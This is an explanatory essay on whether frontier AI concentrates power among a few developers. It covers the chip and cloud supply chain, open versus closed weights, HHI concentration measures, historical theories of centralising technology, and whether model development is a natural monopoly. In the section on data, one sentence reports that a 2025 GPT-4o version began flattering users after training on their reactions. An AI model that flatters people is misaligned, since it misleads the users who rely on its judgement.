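# Whether AI concentrates power in a few developers, and whether a more varied path of development would be safer

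## How frontier AI is made and sold, and how concentration is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer questions, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. The organisations that train them are called frontier developers. In December 2026 there were few frontier developers, nearly all in the United States and China.

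When only a few companies develop AI, they set the terms for everyone else, and their influence may reach beyond their own market into politics. With many developers, a business that dislikes one company's prices or rules can switch to another, and no single company decides how the technology develops. The number of developers may also affect safety, though people disagree about whether having more would help or hurt. In *Who Wins AI?*, the policy adviser Gahntz (2026) reduces the economic uncertainty to two questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz argues that, depending on the answers, profit and power could end up in quite different parts of the industry.

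### From minerals to applications

An AI product comes at the end of a long chain of inputs. Economists call a firm upstream if it supplies an input to another firm, and downstream if it buys that input and sells nearer to the final customer. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, follows the chain from the finished model back to the metals. This section follows it in the opposite direction, from the metals to the finished model.

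Chips and the power systems that supply them need silicon, copper, graphite, rare earths and small quantities of metals such as gallium. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, mostly in China, where the Aluminum Corporation of China (Chalco) is a leading producer.

Making an AI chip takes several companies. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints Nvidia's circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light, made by the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix of South Korea makes the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory into one part, a step called advanced packaging.

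A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these parts, with the electricity, cooling and fast connections they need to work together on a single job. Electricity is unusual among the layers because no single company leads it and the difficulty is getting connected. According to Akimitsu, a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to join the grid. Companies with many data centres rent out computing power to others, a service known as the cloud. Amazon is its largest seller.

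Model developers such as Anthropic rent or build this capacity and train models on it. Applications are the products people use, such as chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. A company without its own model can still make an application by paying a developer for each request and adding its own interface and data, then charge customers for the result.

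Some companies operate in several layers of the AI industry. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them, including a coding tool called Antigravity. A start-up with a rival coding tool may therefore buy access to a model, and the computing power that runs it, from a competitor.

### Training, running and access

A model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, or weights, determine what it does. There are billions or even trillions of these numbers, and they are not set by hand. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on tasks with graded answers, so that it follows instructions,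 writes working code and refuses some requests. The result is a file of numbers that costs the same to produce whether ten people or a billion use the model.

Running the model is a separate, recurring expense. The model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, with each pass through its parameters, and developers usually charge by the token. Google charged $3 per million tokens sent to Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and $15 per million tokens the model wrote, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On a set of difficult tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and compares their prices, Neon at its highest setting took about 21 minutes and cost $6.44 per task.

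Developers need compute, or computing power, both to train models and to run them. Using more compute to run a model also improves its answers, because the model can work through a problem at greater length before it replies. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at about ten times the cost per task. Two customers who pay for the same model can therefore get quite different capability from it.

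Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control. A customer sends a request over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives the answer but not the weights. The developer can change the price, turn a customer away, watch for misuse or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is a model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that others can run and alter it. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines, and a company can train it further for a special purpose. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer has no practical way to recall it.

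A model with open weights still needs compute to run. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own servers, since other organisations would supply the machines.

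People often call these models open source, a term that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, so that others can study and repeat the whole process. Few developers do this. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences also differ. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lets anyone use, change and resell its models, whereas Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert adds that courts have not yet tested many of these conditions.

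### The leading developers in December 2026

The leading models came from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini 4 models). Which company ranked first depended on the test. Fable 5.2 had the top score on 3 December in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index designed to track models over time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. On Arena, where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week to 22 November and Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly list from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

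Two more American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI, train models close to this level. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first overall, but Meta's Muse Wonder and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 both beat it on a test of office work.

The strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November, is the largest open model in the world by number of parameters, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. DeepSeek, Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) and Alibaba (Qwen) also publish weights. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were published on 1 December, ranked highest among American open-weight models, and both Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by some months.

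All these rankings cover models that outsiders can use, so they are a good guide to what customers can buy but a poorer one to what each developer has. The leading laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. A developer needs time to test a new model, may use it for its own research in the meantime, and may decide never to sell it. Release can also be partial. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, only customers Google had selected could use it. Raschka therefore dates each score from the day a model became publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

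### Market share and the HHI

A firm's market share is its portion of all sales in a market. A list of shares is awkward to compare with another list, so competition authorities condense it into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The recipe in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) is to square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. For four firms of equal size:

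25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 4 × 625 = 2,500

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Both markets have four sellers, but the second scores higher because squaring gives large shares extra weight. The firm with 40 per cent of sales contributes more than half of that market's score. A seller with the whole market would give the maximum score of 10,000 (100²), while a hundred equal sellers would give 100.

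Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is exactly 4 for the first market and about 3.3 for the second, which has four firms of unequal size.

US agencies treat a market as moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and as highly concentrated above 1,800. A market of six equal firms scores 1,667, and one of five scores 2,000. The agencies use the index mainly to judge mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 per cent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with evidence.

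A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 20 and 10 per cent in the second example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, from 3,000 to 3,400, and the presumption would apply. The presumption does not apply to a firm that reaches the same size by winning customers, because there is no merger to review.

The 1,800 threshold is a matter of judgement. The agencies adopted it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023 because, they said, the older figure better matched the law and the risk to competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Justice Department, confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

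A concentration index depends on accurate market shares, which are hard to get for AI. Revenue, users, tokens and the number of models released each give different shares. Akimitsu measures the use of frontier models with shares from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. This data is public and convenient, but it leaves out everyone who buys directly from a developer.

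Small sellers are also hard to account for, because sources often group them together as "others". Akimitsu's method adds up the squares of the named shares only, so it gives a minimum. If two firms hold 40 and 30 per cent and "others" hold the remaining 30, the method gives 2,500, but the true figure would be 3,400 if "others" were a single company.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Ten developers with a tenth of the market each score 1,000. If five are American and five are Chinese, the same market scores 5,000 when counted by country. A buyer comparing prices would care about the score by company, while a government worried about depending on foreign suppliers would care about the score by country.

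### Three meanings of concentration

People who call AI concentrated may mean that it has few sellers, that few companies own an input everybody needs, or that few people can make decisions about it. These often occur together, but each can exist without the others.

The HHI measures concentration in the sense of few sellers. A high score does not by itself prove that customers are worse off. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who cautions that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers from weaker ones, so one has to ask why it rose.

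The power that comes from owning a needed input depends on whether buyers have substitutes. A supplier with no share of the final market can still stop production there if nobody else makes its input. Such a point in the supply chain is called a chokepoint. Its owner can practise foreclosure, which means using control of an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals who need it. A concentration index that covers only application sellers would not show this power.

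Power concentration, in this sense, means that a few people or organisations gain control over decisions that others can no longer check or overrule, such as whether to release a model, refuse a customer or change what the model will and will not do. It concerns people and institutions more than markets.

If ten companies each sell a tenth of all AI applications, the index is 1,000, at the bottom of the moderate band. If all ten run on one developer's model and could not quickly switch to another, the index for applications is still 1,000, but there is a chokepoint one layer up. If the developer's founder also holds most of the voting shares, the founder can change the terms for all ten companies and their customers. If a regulator must approve those terms, as many regulators do for a local water company, the chokepoint remains but the founder no longer decides alone.

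## What it means for a technology to centralise power

A founder who holds most of a company's voting shares gets that power from company law, and a regulator can limit it. Some writers look for a source of power in the technology itself, arguing that certain machines lend themselves to central control under almost any law, while other machines lend themselves to local control. This idea is much older than today's AI, and the people who developed it disagree about which feature of a machine has this effect.

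### Orwell, Mumford, Winner and Thiel

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He thought tanks and battleships favoured the state, while muskets and hand grenades favoured its opponents. Workshops almost anywhere could make muskets, which in his account helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build the atomic bomb, so he expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them.

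Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have returned the world to barbarism.

Orwell's forecast was only partly right. The bomb stayed hard to make, and only nine states have it eighty years later. But it did not hold the Soviet Union together, and the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) counts the collapse of a super-state among the things Orwell failed to foresee. Ease of manufacture also only partly explains his rifle example. The breech-loading rifle was fairly complex, and Orwell's point about the Tibetans and others who fought with it is that they could always get one from somewhere, so trade and smuggling mattered just as much.

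The American historian Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, focused more on who directs the work than on cost. He used "democratic technics" to mean small-scale production that stays under the active direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. He argued that authoritarian technics began with the kings of the fourth millennium BC, who organised thousands of labourers into armies for building and war. He saw this system return in the factory, the nuclear bomb and the computer.

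Mumford thought the modern version had a stronger hold on people because it shared its output with them. He called the bargain a "magnificent bribe", in which everyone may have plenty of food, transport, medical care and entertainment on condition that they ask for nothing the system does not provide. So someone can willingly use a service every day and have no say in how it works. But Mumford's categories are too broad to be much help in judging a particular machine. He insisted that no single invention was the danger. He also counted the makers of computers among the pyramid builders of the age, yet twenty years later millions of people had a computer at home.

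Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people can build many technologies in different ways, with different effects on who holds power. Some of these effects are deliberate, but many are not. His example of an unplanned effect is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had intended this.

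Other technologies may leave less choice, and Winner separates two claims about them. The stronger claim is that a technology *requires* a political arrangement, because in practice it will not work without it. Friedrich Engels believed this of the cotton mill, because the steam engine set the timing and workers therefore had to obey someone even if they owned the mill together. The weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with an arrangement, which suits it well though others would also work. Advocates of solar power said this about democracy. They thought small, scattered panels would help communities run their own affairs, but did not think the panels would work only in a democracy.

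Winner argues that the atomic bomb meets the stronger test, because something so lethal needs a strict chain of command whatever the form of government around it. He distinguishes conditions inside a technical system from those in the society outside, and democracies have kept the bomb under military discipline while holding elections. He worried that the discipline would spread into society. If power stations came to run on plutonium, which terrorists could steal and use, governments might justify surveillance and searches of ordinary citizens as necessary to protect it.

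It is hard to tell from history alone whether a technology requires centralised power or is only compatible with it. The business historian Alfred Chandler showed that American railways grew large managerial hierarchies, and he believed they had to. Winner replies that the record shows that railways and hierarchy are highly compatible, which leaves open whether workers could have run a railway some other way. Similarly, a handful of companies control the frontier models of 2026, which proves that AI is compatible with such control but not that AI requires it.

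Peter Thiel, an investor who founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the best-known version of the argument that AI centralises power. At Stanford University on 31 January 2018, he said that "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" (Stanford News, *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, 2018). Crypto, or cryptocurrency, is digital money such as bitcoin whose records many computers keep jointly, with no central bank. Thiel explained the contrast in an interview with Hewitt, *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (2023), where he called AI a technology for centralising and monitoring data and gave the surveillance of China's population as his example. He also acknowledged that technology is partly neutral and that much depends on how people use it.

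Thiel's contrast concerns who can watch whom. It fits a government that runs face recognition over a million cameras better than it fits a translator who runs a small language model on a laptop. The cryptocurrency side of the contrast has exceptions too, since many owners leave their coins with large exchanges that can freeze their accounts. Thiel has also described how often such judgements change. In a 2019 talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021), he recalled that people expected computers to bring massive centralisation in 1969, expected the opposite in 1999, and had returned to the first view by 2019.

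### Four questions about control

Orwell was asking who can make a technology, and Thiel who can use it to control others. One word, "centralising", covers both, and a technology can be central in one respect and dispersed in another. Four questions keep the meanings apart:

1. Is production central, so that only a few organisations can make the thing?
2. Is ownership central, so that only a few hold it once it exists?
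3. Can the maker withdraw or alter it after sale?
4. Is use central, so that a few people decide what it is for?

| Technology | Production central? | Ownership central? | Can the maker withdraw or alter it? | Use central? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, a few states | Yes, the same states | No sale takes place | Yes, a chain of command |
| Grid electricity | Mostly, in large power stations | Mostly, utilities own plants and wires | Yes, the supplier can cut the customer off | No, customers choose what to plug in |
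| Solar panels | Yes, mostly in Chinese factories | No, many households own them | No, for the panel itself | No |
| Hand printing press | No, local craftsmen could build one | Depends on the law | No | Depends on the law |
| Personal computer | Yes, for the main chips and operating systems | No | Hardly at all in 1985, partly today | No |

Nuclear weapons are centralised in every respect that applies to them, so they are a poor guide to other technologies. Grid electricity and rooftop solar panels make a more instructive comparison because both supply a home with electricity. A family on the grid depends on its supplier at every moment, whereas a family with solar panels depended on a distant factory only when it bought them. If the factory closes, the panels will keep working for decades. Production can therefore be centralised while control is dispersed, provided that buyers get something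 that works without its maker.

That condition can fail in small ways. Solar panels need an inverter, a box that converts their current for household use, and the maker of an internet-connected inverter can change its software remotely. Software companies have gained similar control over personal computers. In 1985, a buyer took home a computer and software on disks, and the software company could not change either afterwards. Today the company can send updates over the internet that add, change or remove functions without the owner doing anything.

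A technology can be easy to produce even when its use is restricted. Craftsmen in many towns could build a printing press, but English law limited printing to licensed printers until 1695.

### The same model on a server and on a disk

For an AI model, the answers depend on where the weights are. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model through the developer's servers to draft letters to patients. Production and ownership are both centralised, because the developer keeps the only copies or chooses who else may host them. The developer can also alter or withdraw the model. Use is only partly centralised, because the hospital decides what to ask for but the developer decides which requests the model will refuse. The hospital is in much the same position as a customer of the electricity grid, except that a power company does not decide what its customers use the electricity for.

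If the hospital downloads an open-weight model instead, production is just as centralised, but the other three answers change. Thousands of organisations may hold their own copies, the developer can no longer alter or withdraw them, and each holder decides how to use its copy and can even train away refusals the developer built in.

The mathematics of the model does not explain this difference, since Kimi K3 gives the same answers on Moonshot's servers as on anyone else's. A model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so whoever holds it can either give others complete control of a copy or keep every copy and sell only answers. The owner of an atomic bomb or a power station has no such choice. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to Winner's flexible technologies than to those that require one arrangement.

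A downloaded model gives less independence than a solar panel, though. It still needs compute, and a cloud company that supplies it can cut users off. They can then move the same file to another host, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. The developer also controls future versions. If it stops publishing weights, the hospital still has its old model, but that model will fall further behind with each new release.

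### Do institutions distribute power instead?

Many social scientists would object to this approach. Winner summarises their view in the maxim that the social or economic system around a technology is what matters, and the technology itself matters little. They are arguing against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society to fit. Laws, for example, determine who may own a press and whether a utility may disconnect a customer who has not paid. On this view, the four questions are merely about property rights, and a legislature could change most of the answers without changing the technology.

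The dispute has centred on Winner's most famous example, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. They were the work of Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s onwards. Winner, following a 1974 biography by Robert Caro, wrote that Moses had the bridges built low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass and poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would find it harder to reach the beach.

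The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found the evidence for this weak. It rested on two conversations held decades after the event. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries anyway, and other roads and a railway led to Long Island. Joerges concluded that the power people see in bridges lies in control rights, the rules about who may use a structure and who may exclude others, and hardly ever in its shape.

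The Cornell historian Thomas Campanella later compared twenty bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on three slightly older parkways. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes his average clearances as 2.73 metres on Moses's road and 2.94 to 3.13 metres on the others. Campanella took this as support for the story that Moses wanted low bridges. But he also confirmed that all the early parkways excluded commercial traffic, including buses, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. A twelve-foot bus is 3.66 metres tall, more than the average clearance on any of the four roads. Moses may well have meant to keep buses out, but the law already barred them when the parkway opened.

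Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, quotes Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro, who said that legislation could change but "You can’t change a bridge after it’s up". A later government could lift the ban on buses with a vote, but it would also have to rebuild the bridges to let the buses through.

This suggests a way to answer the objection without relying on what Moses intended. Technologies change how hard each social arrangement is to set up and maintain, and institutions decide which difficulties to accept. Winner's two claims then differ only in degree. A technology is compatible with central control when that is the easier option, and requires it when every other option would be ruinous. Small tomato growers could in principle have shared a harvester, but they would first have had to organise and finance a cooperative, while a large farm could buy a harvester on its own.

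AI shows the same effect. If a government orders the withdrawal of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, one company can comply within hours. If people have downloaded the weights, enforcing the same order means finding copies on machines all over the world, many in countries where the order has no force. A government that wants wide access gets much of that from published weights, but with a closed model it would have to regulate prices and refusals of service, as it does for electricity.

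Cost alone does not determine whether a technology centralises power, because people sometimes pay a great deal for control. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory because he wanted to break the workers' union. According to Winner, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than skilled workers did. McCormick abandoned them after three years, when the union was gone. A company may likewise keep its model weights private to protect its revenue or prevent misuse, even where publishing them would be technically easy.

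Whether AI centralises power depends on the laws in force and on the alternative it is compared with. A model that runs only on its developer's servers centralises power compared with the same model published openly. Both may centralise power compared with software that thousands of small firms could write for themselves, and some critics think the aim of building general intelligence is itself centralising. In what follows, a technology is centralising if, under given institutions, it shifts control towards fewer people or organisations than its alternatives would.

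## Whether frontier models are a natural monopoly

Only a few organisations make frontier models, and cost may be the reason. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more could. This can happen when a product is so expensive to develop and so cheap to supply afterwards that a second producer mostly repeats the first one's spending. Local water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would roughly double the cost of the network without providing more water.

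Whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on its costs, not on how many sellers it has. Several firms can compete in a natural monopoly for years while losing money, and one firm can dominate a market that is not a natural monopoly, for instance by buying its rivals.

### What a second developer adds to the bill

Economists often start from a simple cost function:

C(q) = F + cq

Here C(q) is the total cost of supplying q units, F is the cost of developing the model, and c is the cost of serving one unit, such as one task for a customer. F does not depend on q, so the average cost of a unit is F/q + c, which falls towards c as q grows.

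When several developers share a market, each has to pay F. To supply a quantity Q, four developers together spend 4F + cQ, which is 3F more than one developer would spend.

In a hypothetical market, a model costs $5 billion to develop and $1 per unit to serve, and customers want 10 billion units. A single firm would spend $5 billion on development and $10 billion on service, or $1.50 per unit. If four firms each developed a model and split the market equally, each would sell 2.5 billion units. Development would then cost each firm $2 per unit, raising its average cost to $3 per unit.

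| Cost of developing one model | Units sold in total | Average cost with one firm | Average cost with four equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 10 billion | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| $5 billion | 100 billion | $1.05 | $1.20 |
| $50 billion | 100 billion | $1.50 | $3.00 |

In a market ten times larger, a single supplier has little advantage. The four firms still spend $15 billion more than one firm would, but that is only 15 cents per unit. Customers may be willing to pay that for a choice of supplier, particularly since a monopolist with costs of $1.05 per unit could charge far more. In the last row, development is also ten times as expensive, and the original gap returns.

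All three rows meet the formal definition of a natural monopoly, because paying F once always costs less than paying it four times. McNish (2026), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, points out that almost all software meets it too. Yet video game makers compete fiercely, because players want variety. So it is more useful to ask how much money a single supplier would save and what customers would lose.

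Much therefore depends on whether development costs grow with the market. The economist John Sutton studied endogenous sunk costs, which are sums that firms choose to spend on making a product better or better known and cannot recover if they leave the market. Research and advertising are typical examples. If the cost of setting up is fixed, growing demand makes room for more firms. But if spending more improves the product and customers choose better products, each firm in a larger market has reason to spend more, and the higher costs leave no room for additional firms.

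Suppose the price in the invented case stays at $3, which is $2 above the cost of service. Selling 10 billion units then leaves $20 billion, enough to pay for four models at $5 billion each. Selling 100 billion units leaves $200 billion, enough for forty models at $5 billion each but only four at $50 billion each. An industry can therefore grow tenfold and still have only a few firms, although Sutton's mechanism does not reduce the number to one.

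### The argument that one developer will win

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. The revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), keeps most of the argument but is more cautious because the market had changed.

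The argument begins with fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. They assumed that running a finished model costs little by comparison. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use.

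Developers also have economies of scope: one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in a program, so its developer can spread the cost of training it over many industries.

Newcomers need data and skilled people too, and both are scarce. Developers were running out of good public text, and many of its owners had begun to block their access. One study found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. The shortage favours companies with their own stores of emails, videos and searches. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer often has to pay more to hire them away from leading developers.

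Other forces help whoever is already ahead. People's use of a model gives its developer data for improving it, and habit keeps customers with the service they know. A developer can also use its best model to speed up work on the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If these forces are strong enough, the market may tip, meaning that a small lead attracts customers, who enlarge the lead until rivals give up. Many online platforms went this way in the early 2000s, competing at heavy losses for years before a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits. But Korinek and Vipra say that a social network is more useful to people when their friends join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other users.

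The Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania (2022) found in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. Narechania argued that public regulation is typically better than competition in those cases.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examined the whole AI supply chain. They expect that in many fields only one or a few underlying models will emerge for each class of application, such as generating language or images. Their reasoning centers on data from use. The first product on the market learns from customers before any rival can, so it answers later queries better and attracts more customers.

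Korinek and Vipra also collected evidence against a natural monopoly. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. The leading models were close in quality. Based on ratings at the time, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut its price per unit of output by 92 per cent in less than twenty months. xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding.

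### Development costs since 2025

Developers rarely disclose what a frontier model costs. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) put the cost of training GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and report speculation that GPT-5, released in 2025, cost about $1 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite another estimate, that training costs rise two- to threefold each year. At that rate, a cost of $130 million in 2023 would grow to between $1 billion and $3.5 billion in 2026. This extrapolation covers only the final training run and excludes experiments, failed runs and salaries.

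Narechania conceded in 2022 that ordinary software cost far less to develop than a power plant and an electric grid cost to build, so competition in software wasted less money. This contrast is much weaker for frontier models, since a few billion dollars would pay for a large gas-fired power station.

Goldstein and Salib reply that whether frontier models are a natural monopoly depends on the ratio of fixed costs to demand. They cite expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI and estimate that running its models costs perhaps $5 billion. A training bill of $1 billion does not look prohibitive next to those sums.

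Their figures also allow a rough check on Sutton's mechanism. Analysts valued the generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023 and estimated OpenAI's share at 39 per cent, or about $1.2 billion. Training GPT-4 therefore cost roughly 8 per cent of OpenAI's annual sales, and training GPT-5 cost about the same share of much larger sales two years later. The data is too poor to establish that the two percentages are equal, but it suggests that training costs and revenue both rose about tenfold, as one would expect if developers spend more when they can earn more.

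A developer must also spend on more than the training run to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies operate at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in research, development and growth. But a developer that stopped doing research would soon be selling an outdated model. If it has to repeat that spending for every generation, the spending belongs in F, which is then much larger than $1 billion.

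Investors have so far been willing to pay. In February 2026, OpenAI's funding round reached $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Some of that money buys data centres that answer customers' requests, and their cost belongs mostly in c because they have to grow with the number of requests. The cost of data centres that train models and run experiments belongs in F. In either case, the need for so much capital keeps out most would-be competitors, but only costs that a second developer would have to duplicate make the market a natural monopoly.

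The cost of matching an existing model, however, keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. In their analogy, if the cost of laying railway track fell as quickly, a competitor could build the same line two years later for an eighth of the price. A developer that only wants to match last year's models therefore faces a small and shrinking fixed cost, which helps explain the supply of open-weight competitors. The fixed cost is rising, though, for a developer that wants to sell the best model. Whether frontier models are a natural monopoly therefore depends partly on how many customers insist on the best.

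### The cost of running a model

When Korinek and Vipra called running costs low, most requests to a model produced a short reply. Reasoning models now work through a problem at length before answering, and agents may call a model hundreds of times during one task. Gemini 4 Neon's price of $6.44 per test task may differ from Google's own cost, but it is far above the near-zero cost of selling another copy of a video game.

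A high cost of serving each unit (c) weakens the case for a single supplier. If c were $10 in the first row of the table, the average cost would be $10.50 with one firm and $12.00 with four. Having four suppliers would then raise the average cost by 14 per cent, instead of doubling it as it does at the table's value of c.

For any given task, though, c tends to fall. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and only $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model released in August 2025. Longer reasoning offsets part of the saving because the model writes more tokens for each task.

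Limited capacity can also make room for a second firm. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. A second factory would be a waste, but if demand outgrows the first, a rival may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July 2026 was this kind of limit. The comparison applies to the machines but not to the trained model, which can serve any number of users if there are enough machines to run it. A shortage of machines therefore creates room for more cloud companies, but not necessarily for more model developers.

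### Data, talent and habit

The argument about user data has weakened. Goldstein and Salib write that until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training on more human writing. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, or training on tasks with graded answers. Engineers must design the problems and the virtual environments in which the model works, and users' conversations contribute little. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people.

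*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that competition authorities have overstated how much data keeps new firms out, and that early intervention could harm innovation. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch improves a model much less than the one before.

User data could become important again for training models to do jobs like an electrician's, because a program cannot easily check that work the way it can check a proof. Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model for such jobs might require people to carry out its instructions on site. Good training environments are expensive, so a developer that needs less user data may have higher fixed costs (F) instead.

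*Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* (Ribera Martínez, 2026) distinguishes learning across users from learning within a single user. Learning across users improves the product for everyone, which favours the developer with the most customers. Learning within a user adapts the product to one person or company, for instance by remembering past projects. This does nothing for new customers, but it makes existing ones reluctant to leave, because a new supplier would have to start from scratch. These switching costs (the money, time and trouble of changing supplier) can protect several developers at once, each with its own customers, so they give developers market power without making the market a natural monopoly.

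Some customers can avoid these costs by using several suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing. McNish gives the example of drivers and passengers who keep both Uber and Lyft on their phones. A programmer who reaches models through an API can often use several suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly subscriptions discourage multi-homing, because a second subscription costs the full price however little the customer uses it.

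Habit clearly has some effect on which model people use. In late 2024, OpenAI had far more users than its rivals, although the best models were about equally good. By March 2026, however, Anthropic was narrowing the revenue gap with OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had passed $25 billion, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite.

Skilled people have also moved between companies more than the theory suggested. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Both start-ups got ahead of Google, even though Google had more money and computing power and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But the start-ups needed large investments from other technology companies to do so.

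### Several leaders at once

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led at least one prominent ranking, so the market had not tipped towards a single developer. No developer had moved out of its rivals' reach by using its AI to build better AI, at least judging by the models that outsiders could test.

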